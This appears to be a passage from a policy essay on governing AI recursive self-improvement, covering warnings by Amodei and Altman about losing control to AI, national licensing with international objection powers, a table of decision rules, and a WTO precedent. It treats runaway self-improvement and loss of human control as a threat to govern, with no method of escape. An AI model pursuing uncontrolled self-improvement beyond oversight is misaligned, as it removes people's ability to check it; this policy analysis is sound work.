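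Amodei and Altman, who each head one of those developers, attended. Amodei told the Council that poorly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both wanted safeguards and warned against concentrating the technology's power in one company or country. Amodei asked for common testing standards, ways to verify what models can do, and an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons. A common test would help an approver, but each company could still proceed after taking it. Responding for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre said every country should require licenses before both development and release, and should halt RSI altogether.

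### A license at home and an objection abroad

Several designs would share the decision between levels of authority. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) describes steps from coordinated national licensing to a joint international laboratory and finally prohibition. The network of safety institutes in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would add another level, with the power to pause work above a compute threshold.

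Suppose a developer had to propose each large self-improvement run to its national regulator, which had 60 days to grant or refuse a license. For runs above a higher threshold, an international body would receive the same file on the first day and could object before the 60 days ran out. The two reviews would overlap, so the second would add no delay unless the body found a problem. Most automated research would never reach the international body. The effect of its review would depend on whether it or the national regulator had the final say.

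| Power of the international body above the threshold | If it does nothing | If only the developer's government wants the run |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The run waits | The run stays illegal |
| Objection by majority vote | The run goes ahead | The majority can stop it |
| Objection, with a veto for the developer's government | The run goes ahead | The run goes ahead |
| Power to convene states | The run goes ahead | The run goes ahead after a meeting |

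An objection adds little more than publicity if the developer's own government can veto it, but letting a simple majority of states impose one might drive the United States out of the treaty. As a compromise, a panel of experts could object, and the objection would stand unless a large majority of states voted to lift it. The World Trade Organization has used an even stronger version of this rule since 1995, under which rulings take effect unless every member opposes them. But the United States later disabled the organization's appeals court by refusing to approve new judges, so the treaty would also need a way to fill seats on the panel when a member refused to cooperate.

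A layered system could still start with a power to object and require consent only for the largest step, such as handing the whole design of a successor to AI. That would keep the body small and give it time to develop criteria on less dangerous cases. But it would be a poor choice if self-improvement could get out of control before anyone took that step. The ban in Scher and colleagues' draft would then be safer.

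Neither the United States nor the European Union currently requires a license for AI self-improvement, so an international body would have no license to review there and no official to carry out its objection. Congress could pass one law that requires a license for runs above a threshold and requires the regulator to suspend it whenever the international panel objects.
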